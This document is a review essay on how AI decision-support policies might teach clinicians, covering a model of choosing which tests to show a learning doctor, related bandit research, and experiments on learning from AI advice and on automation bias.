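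### Finding the best policy

The system can score independent tests separately and recommend the top few. But when tests are correlated, a test's value depends on which others the doctor sees, because two tests that reveal nearly the same thing are worth little more than one.

Guan and colleagues prove that choosing the best set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof uses a single patient and a doctor whose weights are already correct, so the difficulty doesn't come from teaching. It turns a known puzzle about networks into a choice of tests. The puzzle is to pick k points so that every line in the network touches at least one of them. Each point becomes a test, and each line becomes a slight correlation between two tests. Two connected tests that both go unseen add extra error, so anyone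 who could always find the best k tests could also solve the puzzle.

They also show that no method can get as close to the best answer as we like with only a moderate increase in computing time (unless P = NP, which few researchers expect). The proof doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, 5% of the best answer, which would be close enough for most hospitals. Their conclusion that there is no hope of a fast, nearly optimal method therefore goes too far.

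For a limited number of patients, Guan and colleagues find the exact answer with a dynamic programme, which solves a long problem by extending the solutions to shorter ones. This works because the doctor's weights depend only on how many times she has seen each test, not on the order. If the system shows one of two tests to each of 600 patients, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences, but they end in only 601 different pairs of counts. After each patient, the programme keeps only the sequence with the lowest total error for each pair of counts, then extends each kept sequence by one patient in every possible way. After the last patient, it picks the sequence with the lowest total error.

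The table of counts grows very quickly with the number of tests, and could need more than 10²⁷ entries for ten tests and 600 patients. A truncated version therefore plans only for the first patients and then repeats the last set it chose. In simulations with two tests and a patience of 0.99, planning for 120 patients performed at least 99% as well as planning for 600 and took at most 4% of the time.

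The guarantee for the truncated version is much weaker than this result. With a patience of 0.99, patients after the 120th still carry 30% of the total weight, and the guarantee allows for the worst possible choices for all of them. The plan would have to cover 459 patients to bring that share below 1%. For larger problems of up to 25 tests, Guan and colleagues tried a shortcut that keeps only the most promising sequences at each step. Nobody can compute the exact answer for problems that large, so we don't know how close the shortcut comes to it.

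### What the simulations found

Guan and colleagues then compared policies in simulations. The main simulations used two tests, let the system show one at a time, and drew the true weights and the doctor's starting weights at random. They measured performance as the best policy's total error divided by the total error of the policy in question.

The best stationary policy achieved 93% of optimal performance at a correlation of 0.5 but 53% at 0.99, where its total error was nearly twice as large as necessary. Faster learning widened the gap from optimal performance, as we would expect from the threshold formula. When Guan and colleagues raised the learning speed from 1.05 to 1.20 at a correlation of 0.5, the stationary policy's score fell from 97% to 89%.

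In one example with slow learning, the best policy didn't vary its recommendations at correlations up to 0.5. At 0.6 it varied them for 49 patients, and at 0.99 for more than 150. Across 20 random cases with a correlation of 0.99, the best policy varied its recommendations for an average of 121 patients. With a patience of 0.99, the first 121 patients carry about 70% of the total weight, so at very high correlations the policy mostly explores and commits late.

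Exploration was much shorter when the system could show two of the three tests, averaging no more than 24 patients at any correlation, because the doctor saw most of the tests each time and had less to infer. This suggests that the problem is most serious when the budget covers only a small share of the relevant tests.

A real system would have some of its inputs wrong. Guan and colleagues tested this on a single two-test example with a correlation of 0.8, giving the system one incorrect input at a time and then running its policy in the true model. When the input was wrong by 10%, the policy kept at least 98.4% of its performance on average. Larger errors had very different effects:

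| Input that is wrong by 50% | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| How fast the doctor learns | 1.5% |
| The correlation, when the system calculates her error | 9.4% |
| How she infers an unseen result from a seen one | 19.0% |

Learning speed would be hard to measure, but conveniently it matters little. The system depends most on an accurate model of how the doctor reasons about tests she hasn't seen, and that reasoning is probably even harder to measure. In these simulations the doctor always inferred correctly, and the only errors were in the system's model of her reasoning.

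The pattern held when Guan and colleagues tried skewed test results, a less severe penalty for large errors, and a different learning curve, although they used only three random cases for each. The study involved no clinicians and used no patient data. Like the earlier model, it also assumed that every test costs the same, an assumption that matters more for a policy that recommends tests partly to teach.

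### Exploring to teach and exploring to find out

The phrase "explore-then-commit" comes from research on multi-armed bandits, problems in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A company using this strategy to choose between two website layouts might show each to half its visitors for a week and then keep the more profitable one.

*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proved that this approach is never the best one in a standard version of the problem with two options. Compared with always choosing the better option, it loses about twice as much in the long run as the best strategy, which never commits completely. A company that has committed can't go back if the layout it chose starts to perform poorly.

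The system in Guan and colleagues' model already has the true weights, the doctor's weights and her learning rate, so it varies the tests only to teach her. It can plan every recommendation before the first patient arrives, and no later observation would give it a reason to change the plan. The result of Garivier and colleagues therefore doesn't count against the policy in the model, but it is a warning for anyone building a real system, which would have to infer the doctor's beliefs from her decisions. If such a system stopped varying its recommendations on a fixed date, it might never detect that she still misjudged a test.

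Some bandit problems are closer to the doctor's situation. In *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024), an option's reward grows the more often someone chooses it, much as a test becomes more useful to a doctor who keeps using it. In *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024), choosing one option can also improve others, just as learning about oxygen saturation makes an X-ray more useful. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard in this setting.

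In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps a person who is still learning which options give the most reward. The robot sees her choices but not her rewards. The researchers found that people who do better alone don't always do better with help, because the robot can help more when a person's choices reveal what she has learned. A doctor whose decisions are hard to interpret might be hard to teach for the same reason.

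Whether people need to explore depends on the feedback they get. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a person who is learning when to act on an AI's stated confidence. She finds out the truth after every case, whatever she decided, as when a doctor starts an antibiotic at once and the culture result arrives later. She doesn't have to explore, because she can work out what the other decision would have achieved.

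If the learner has five levels of confidence and the AI has 20, she has 100 combinations to learn about. But if the chance of disease never falls as either confidence rises, she needs only five cut-offs for the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this makes learning faster. Their learner gets better at using the AI, while the doctor in Guan and colleagues' model gets better at medicine. Only the doctor depends on the system to choose what she can learn about.

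### What the doctor has to infer and learn

The case for variety depends on the doctor making inferences about tests she hasn't seen. People seem to infer missing information, but not by a single rule. In the experiment reported in *Adapting to an Uncertain World*, participants judged causes from observations, some of them ambiguous. About 95% said they had used some strategy to estimate the ambiguous ones, and they changed strategy depending on what other information they had.

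People may also ignore correlations. Lyu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of her own information, even though both draw on the same evidence. If a doctor similarly ignored the correlation between tests, she would infer nothing about oxygen from an X-ray, so her wrong weight for oxygen would do no harm while the oxygen test stayed hidden. In the example with two equal tests, it would then be best to always show the same one, however correlated they were.

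A more serious doubt concerns how the doctor learns. Noti and colleagues assume that she learns about each test separately, which they justify by the tests' independence. Guan and colleagues keep the assumption although their tests are correlated. In their model, a doctor who only ever sees test 1 learns to give it a weight of 1, which is correct for someone who also gives test 2 its proper weight. But if she learned by noticing how patients with each result turn out, she would find that test 1 predicts more than its own contribution, because a high result on it tends to come with a high result on test 2. At a correlation of 0.5 she would settle on a weight of 1.5, and her error would fall to 0.75, the same as with alternation. Repetition would then be no worse than alternation in the long run. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor might learn indirectly about tests she hasn't seen,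 but leave this to future work.

Such a doctor could still make mistakes without the system. If she began ordering test 2 herself and gave it its proper weight, but still gave test 1 a weight of 1.5, she would double-count the information the two tests share. Varied recommendations might therefore improve her unassisted performance more than her assisted performance, although only assisted performance counts in the model.

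As in the earlier model, the doctor never forgets and always learns the true weight with enough practice. The proof that the best policy settles on one set of tests assumes that her weights for unseen tests stay fixed. If those weights drifted through lack of practice, as skill does in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the system might have to bring the other tests back from time to time.

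## Experiments that compare policies for giving advice

In the models, the doctor learns from every test she sees, so the system only has to choose which tests to show her. Experimenters have studied the more basic question of whether people learn anything from advice, and whether that depends on how and when they get it. Nearly all the participants were lay people who took part online for less than an hour.

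### Explanations without answers

Two studies from 2022 shaped the later experiments. In one, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions about each fact, the first alone, the second with help from a simulated AI, and the third alone again. For some facts, they had no AI help and were told only whether their answer was right.

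Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. They tried a different form of help in each of three experiments, each with 221 to 268 participants.

| Help from the AI | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards, alone | Gain afterwards with right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
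| Own choice first, then answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without an answer taught people more than right-or-wrong feedback did. Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated that experiment with 270 new participants. They suggest that people who are given the answer don't need to think about the explanation. Someone who reads only that avocados are high in fat still has to work out which meal to choose.

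Requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, the usual remedy for automation bias, improved their decisions but did not increase learning. Participants did learn when they received the same explanation as feedback after they had answered, with a gain of 0.35. Perhaps people pay more attention to feedback on their own answers than to advice they can ignore, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

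The forms of help can be compared only indirectly, because each was tested in a separate experiment with a different mix of paid workers and volunteers. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in one design and to the answer in the others. The simulated AI was always right, and participants answered the final questions within minutes of receiving help, so the experiments didn't test the effects of bad advice or whether knowledge lasted.

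### Advising only when it is likely to help

The other early study, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), varied when the advice appeared. In it, 1,096 online workers were asked to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. After each estimate, the system decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate. If it did, the participant could revise their own.

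Noti and Chen trained the advising policy on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. They compared it with no advice, advice every time, advice at random, and an ideal policy that used the real outcomes to advise only when the algorithm was closer. The score in the table is one minus the average squared error.

| When advice appeared | Score for final estimates | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
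|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.5% |
| Every time | 0.770 | 58.0% |
| At random | 0.755 | 56.8% |
| When the trained policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 62.5% |
| Only when it really was closer | 0.825 | 60.6% |

The trained policy gave advice on 37% of the defendants and led to better estimates than giving advice on all of them. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. That is only slightly more than the roughly 0.78 someone would have scored by answering 30% every time, since about three in ten defendants broke their release terms. Much of the benefit may have come from discouraging extreme estimates rather than from helping people tell one defendant from another.

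The last column of the table measures learning, since participants made their first estimate for each defendant before seeing any advice on that defendant. These estimates improved during the session only under the trained and ideal policies. But the measure counts ties with the algorithm, so participants could improve on it by learning to answer as the algorithm would. When the estimates were compared with what the defendants did, they improved steadily only under the ideal policy. No real system could use that policy, because it depends on knowing the outcome in advance.

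The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and participants who saw its advice every time also learned to avoid doing so. They estimated zero about 2% of the time, compared with 10.5% for people without advice and 11% for those under the trained policy. People without advice were more accurate than usual when they estimated zero, so this is a small example of mis-skilling, which selective advice seems to have prevented.

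Noti and Chen also describe a "scarcity effect". When advice appeared at random, people who got less of it followed it more closely. This fits the worry that doctors will start ignoring a system that advises them constantly, but there is another possible explanation. The random policy gave no advice when the person and the algorithm already agreed, so people who thought like the algorithm saw less advice and may also have been more willing to accept it.

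The wording of the advice also differed between conditions. Advice under the trained policy included a warning that the participant's estimate was probably far off, whereas advice under the random policy gave only the algorithm's figure. Some of the trained policy's advantage may therefore come from the warning, and from participants being reassured when they received no advice.

### Choosing the help by reinforcement learning

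Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made learning one of the policy's goals. Participants read about a fictional person and decided which of two sets of exercises would suit that person better. The researchers chose this task because, like choosing a treatment, it involves weighing someone's goals, preferences and health. A simulated AI picked the better set about three times in four.

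The system could give no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Buçinca and colleagues modeled the choice among these as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each one brings a reward and can change the situation for the next. They described the situation, or state, by the topic of the question (exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition) and four yes-or-no features: whether the AI was right, whether the participant had done well on that topic so far, whether they had done well on the opening questions, and whether they were high in "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. That gives 64 states.

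The reward for each piece of help was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same topic correctly without help. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later answer counts. This reward counts unassisted performance directly, unlike the models of Noti and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues.

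To find out which help worked, Buçinca and colleagues first gave 142 people help chosen largely at random. They then applied Q-learning, a method that keeps a score, Q, for each kind of help in each state and adjusts it after every recorded answer:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, s is the state, a is the help given, and s′ is the state that followed. The number α sets how far one answer moves the score, and γ is a discount factor, which has the same role as patience in the models. max Q(s′, a′) is the score of the best help available in the next state. The finished policy gives whichever help has the highest score. The learning is "offline" because it uses only old records, without experimenting on the people being helped.

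Buçinca and colleagues produced one policy for accuracy (λ = 0, γ = 0), one for learning (λ = 1, γ = 0.99) and, for their second experiment, one for both (λ = 0.5, γ = 0). They had little data for this, with 142 people each answering 24 questions with the various kinds of help, or about 13 answers for each of the 256 scores. They had even less data on learning, because each test of it contained only one question per topic.

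The accuracy policy mostly showed the recommendation when the AI was right and hid it when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a real system can only estimate when it is wrong. Their accuracy results therefore show what selective help could at best achieve.

In the first experiment, with 316 people, the accuracy policy led to more correct decisions than showing a recommendation with an explanation every time. Participants high in need for cognition got 75% right under the accuracy policy, against 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. People low in need for cognition learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but no more than when they saw a recommendation every time. For people high in need for cognition, the policy made no clear difference to learning.

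The second experiment, with 964 people, compared six policies. Participants answered nine test questions, then 15 questions with help, then nine more test questions.

| Policy | People | Correct decisions with help | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation every time | 146 | Fewer than with the accuracy policy | No clear difference from the optimised policies |
| Explanation only | 160 | Fewer than with the accuracy policy | More than with constant recommendations, but only for people low in need for cognition |
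| Random help | 166 | Fewer than with the accuracy policy | No clear difference from the optimised policies |
| Optimised for accuracy | 161 | The most; 77% for people low in need for cognition, against 73% for the AI alone | No clear difference from the learning or combined policy |
| Optimised for learning | 159 | Fewer than with the accuracy policy | No clear difference from any other policy |
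| Optimised for both | 172 | No clear difference from the accuracy policy | No clear difference from any other policy |

Reinforcement learning improved immediate decisions, but its one success at teaching didn't recur in the larger experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice. They also suggest that the explanations taught facts about exercises but not how to weigh one consideration against another, which is what the doctor in the models has to learn.

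The result for explanations alone partly supports Gajos and Mamykina. People low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. In those cases, the AI's explanation was true but irrelevant, such as that running is intense exercise when the person wanted to become more flexible. Participants could learn a correct fact and choose the wrong exercises because of it.

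### What random help shows about variety

People learned surprisingly well under the random policy, which is the closest these experiments come to testing variety for its own sake. Those high in need for cognition learned slightly more from it than from the policy optimised for learning, by 0.29 standard deviations, though the margin of error just reached zero. Those low in need for cognition learned about the same amount from either policy. In both groups, the random policy also matched the combined policy.

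This counts against the learning policy, but it isn't good evidence for variety. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference in learning between any two of the six policies when they compared them all together. A random policy also sometimes gives an explanation without an answer and sometimes gives no help, and either might teach people something even if variety itself doesn't. People made worse immediate decisions with the random policy than with the accuracy policy. Noti and Chen likewise found that advice at random times led to worse final estimates than advice every time.

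Random help in the exercise experiments also differed from the varied recommendations in Guan and colleagues' model, which show the doctor results that she would otherwise have to guess. Participants in the experiments always saw the full description of the person, so varying the help could not reveal any hidden information.

### Explaining the likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca and others used explanations that took account of what the participant was likely to get wrong, unlike those in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives*. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one option is better than a particular alternative. For a 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the explanation might be that many people would choose resistance training, which is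 better for muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

To generate these explanations, the system scored each exercise with two sets of weights, one fitted to an expert's choices and the other to lay people's. It used the lay weights to predict the likely mistake and the expert weights to explain what was wrong with it. In the models' terms, these were estimates of the person's own weights and the true weights. The models allow the system only to show or hide evidence, but this system could explain people's mistakes to them.

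In the experiment, 628 people each chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. They answered five questions alone, 14 with one of the forms of help, and five more alone. The scores below are for the last five questions, adjusted for how well each person did at the start.

| Help during the middle questions | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation, with reasons for it only | 39% |
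| Recommendation, compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own choice first, then a comparison with it | 43% |
| Recommendation, compared with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People who saw the comparison with the predicted mistake learned more than those who saw only reasons for the recommendation. While they had the help, they made 56% of their decisions correctly, compared with 58% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a system can teach people without making their decisions noticeably worse while they use it.

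It is less clear that predicting the mistake helped. The predicted mistake beat a random alternative by six percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison with no help is harder to trust, because the researchers removed people who got fewer than 20% of the questions right from the groups that had AI, but not from the group that had no help. That would make the AI groups look better, though it shouldn't affect comparisons between them.

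None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help answered 14% of questions correctly, about half the rate of those who worked without it. How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Finding the support that suits each person

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns which support suits them as they use it. The policies discussed so far came from data on other people. Modiste treats the choice of support as a contextual bandit, a version of the multi-armed bandit in which the best option depends on the case.

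For each new question, Modiste estimates how likely the person is to make a mistake with each form of support. It picks the form with the lowest estimate, adjusted to favor forms it has less data on. After the person answers, it updates its estimates based on whether they were right. If someone keeps getting mathematics questions wrong when they see a language model's answer but right when they don't, Modiste will start to hide the answer on mathematics questions.

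Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways of making the estimate. LinUCB assumes that the chance of a mistake varies linearly with the features of the question. The nearest-neighbour method averages the person's errors on the most similar questions they have already answered with that support. It generally worked better, probably because people's accuracy doesn't vary linearly with those features.

The researchers tested Modiste on 80 online participants, 30 of whom identified animals in 100 pictures. They had corrupted some of the pictures and some of the support, so that people needed different help with different animals. A participant could work alone, see a model's prediction, or see how several other people had labelled the picture. Over the last ten pictures, the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste led to fewer mistakes than any fixed form of support or a policy based on what suited most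 people.

The other 50 participants answered 60 quiz questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Modiste led to fewer mistakes than no help, but no fewer than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better with the answer on most topics. Personal policies seem worthwhile only when people need different help on different questions. The picture task was designed so that they did, and it had only five people per policy.

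Modiste minimises mistakes on the present question and doesn't account for learning. Participants found out after each question whether they and the support had been right, so they may well have learned something, but Bhatt and colleagues didn't test them afterwards without support. Modiste also treats a person's chance of a mistake with each form of support as constant. If the person improves, Modiste's older records will understate how well that person can do alone.

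*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked the accuracy of AI output. Their unassisted accuracy rose from 75% in an early round to 83% in a later one, and the form of AI help that had worked best before no longer made a clear difference. The participants may have changed between rounds, so the improvement may not be due to learning. Either way, a system that settled on one form of help after the early round would have kept giving help that people no longer needed.

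### Leaving the choice to the user

A system can also let people ask for help when they want it. How well this policy works depends on the user. When Buçinca and colleagues offered help behind a button, people with a high need for cognition clicked the button 52% of the time, and people with a low need for cognition clicked it 21% of the time. For the second group, help on request was not very different from no help.

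In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Relying on help may have stopped them from learning. But people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask, so the comparison can't establish that the help caused their worse performance.

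Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, had an early version of its AI tool that gave feedback only on request. Asking for it meant interrupting a patient's visit, and few clinicians used the tool. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit automatically. Over time, clinicians using the new version made fewer errors in their first choice of treatment, before the tool had commented on it.

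This result suggests that working clinicians learned from feedback on real patients. But the comparison group had no AI, so the study doesn't show that automatic feedback teaches better than feedback on request. The clinicians also knew the tool would check their choices, and they might be less careful without it.

The closest thing to a policy trial in medical training is an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, which *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses. In a simulated diagnostic task, 289 medical students received either AI advice, advice with a statement of confidence, or feedback after each case on whether they and the AI had been right. They then diagnosed 30 cases without help, all of which depended on a hidden rule. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that what the students learned depended on the policy. But the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so the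 test could not distinguish students who had discovered the rule from those who had only become more inclined to answer "positive".

### How far the experiments support the models

The experiments support the models' starting assumption that the best help for today's decision may not be the best for learning. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, all three forms of help improved decisions by similar amounts, but only one taught people anything extra. The experiments give less support to the idea that teaching people must mean helping them less with the current decision. Contrastive explanations taught people with no clear loss of immediate help, although the models would predict such a loss only for a system that can't explain its recommendations.

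The experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that people learn from whatever they see. Participants who saw an answer with an explanation had all the information they needed, but they learned no more than people who saw neither. This evidence is limited because each person saw each explanation only once, while the doctor in the models may use a test hundreds of times. Still, it suggests that a policy should be judged by how much thinking it leaves to the doctor as well as by what it shows her.

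None of these experiments tested explore-then-commit. Buçinca and colleagues gave random help first and then fixed a policy, but they used different people in each stage, so the researchers learned from the exploration and the people who later used the policy did not. Modiste varies the help it gives the same person throughout, but only to identify what helps that person. A test of explore-then-commit would have to hide some of the evidence, vary what people see for a while, settle on one set, and compare these people with others who had seen that set from the start.

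Such an experiment would also need to last longer. In the example with two equally important tests, alternating overtook repetition only at the 17th patient. Buçinca and colleagues' larger experiment had only 15 assisted questions, spread over three topics, so the kind of benefit the models predict might not have had time to appear.

Results from lay people may also not apply to doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a diagnostic experiment with both groups. Explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice.

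Medical students may be closer to lay people in this respect. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. If experience makes doctors harder to mislead, it might also make them slower to learn from good advice, and we can't find out whether it does from an experiment with lay people.

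## Experiments on whether clinicians learn when the system is wrong

Over a career, it matters more whether a doctor learns to stop following bad advice from software than whether she follows it the first time. Most experiments with clinicians measure only whether they follow wrong advice on a handful of cases. Very few let them see what happened to the patient and adjust.

### Following wrong advice on a single occasion

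The students in the trial by Teng and colleagues had finished their foundation courses but had not begun their main hospital placements. Each answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third of the students had no explanation, a third had a correct AI explanation, and a third had a misleading one that often started from true premises. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study*, a news article about the trial.

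| Explanation | Correct answers | Mean confidence (3-point scale) | Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Reading an explanation made the students more confident, whether it was correct or misleading. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way. Their confidence therefore didn't indicate when they needed help.

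Without help, the students seem to have been guessing, since they chose the right answer 21% of the time and the wrong answer favoured by the misleading explanation about 20% of the time. The misleading explanations raised the share choosing that wrong answer to about 64%, but the correct explanations raised the share choosing the right answer by only two percentage points. Students who believed whatever they read would have gained from the correct explanations too. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more plainly to an option, although the researchers matched the two kinds for length and format.

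*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this trial with a 12-month study of 372 senior students who used AI under supervision on hospital placements. Heavier users later reported better AI literacy and critical thinking. Supervision may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, but the longer study relied on students' self-ratings.

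Qualified doctors also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

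Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If it lowered scores only in those three, it lowered them by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training course may have reduced the harm even though it didn't prevent it. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

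A simple warning may have even less effect than a course. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found that such warnings did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses.

How often doctors follow AI advice varies widely with the setting. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time, and those who were initially right resisted its wrong answer 86% of the time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 71% of questions right alone and 83% with a language model. They resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice with one.

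These studies measure the trust that clinicians bring to a system or form from its appearance. A clinician who follows wrong advice in the first six cases might stop following it after 60 cases, and one who sensibly resists wrong advice today might follow it after a year of good advice.

### An AI signal and a familiar test of equal accuracy

Doctors have had years to learn how much to rely on their ordinary tests. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) compared how physicians treat one of these tests and an equally accurate AI. They surveyed 372 Danish primary-care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. For each of six written cases of a possible urinary tract infection, the physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative signal, and then estimated the chance again.

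The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive one of two signals. One group received the result of a urine dipstick, a cheap and familiar test. The other received a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool that used the dipstick result and the patient's medical history. The researchers told both groups that their signal detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients who had none.

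A positive signal was twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), and a negative signal was a third as likely (20% against 60%). A physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection should therefore go up to 67% after a positive signal and down to 25% after a negative one, which is the larger change.

Physicians who saw the dipstick result responded almost exactly as they should. The average response to the AI would move a physician's estimate from 50% to about 65% after a positive signal or 35% after a negative one, as if the two signals were equally informative. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. About a third of those with the AI barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The rest of the AI group responded fully to positive signals but too little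 to negative ones. After a negative signal, physicians with the AI were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic.

In three further cases, physicians saw both signals. The researchers told some of them, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. These physicians still changed their estimates as much as those who believed the signals were independent. They did not behave like the doctor in Guan and colleagues' model, who understands exactly how her tests are correlated.

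Nobody in the survey found out whether a patient had an infection, so it shows only first reactions to the AI. The dipstick results give the models more support, because they show that doctors can come to weigh a test correctly. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey badly overrated the exercise stress test, and feedback might explain the difference. A doctor who sends urine for culture gets the result within two to four days and can find out whether the dipstick was right. Huang and colleagues instead credit medical training, which teaches doctors that a negative dipstick helps to rule out infection. If they are right, the dipstick results are evidence of the effect of teaching rather than of learning from experience.

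### Sixty patients and a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could oversee an AI and reject its errors, which they note the European Union's AI Act expects people to do in healthcare. They gave physicians an AI that was wrong and enough feedback to discover that it was.

The first experiment included 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience. They were among 120 recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the other 15 failed attention checks. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of their 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had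 recovered.

The labels were unrelated to recovery, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%.

The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. After seeing 60 patients for whom the AI's classification was useless, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

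In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of "lowly sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They had accepted the false label and also come to believe that the drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users.

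### Why the label looked right

The physicians' choices shaped the evidence they saw. The table shows what the average physician would have seen in each group of 30 patients, calculated from how often physicians gave the drug and the recovery rates the researchers set.

| Drug and label | Treated (recovered) | Untreated (recovered) | Share of all 30 who recovered | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
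|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, "highly sensitive" | 27 (19) | 3 (1) | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective, "lowly sensitive" | 17 (12) | 13 (3) | 48% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless, "highly sensitive" | 23 (16) | 7 (5) | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless, "lowly sensitive" | 11 (8) | 19 (13) | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, more of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered because the physicians had treated that group more often. This difference matched what the label had led the physicians to expect.

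To judge how much the drug helped the "highly sensitive" patients, a physician had to compare those she treated with those she didn't, and she had left only about three untreated. There was a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of the three recovered, in which case the drug would seem to raise the chance of recovery by 70 percentage points instead of the true 50. A physician who treated all 30 had no untreated patients for comparison.

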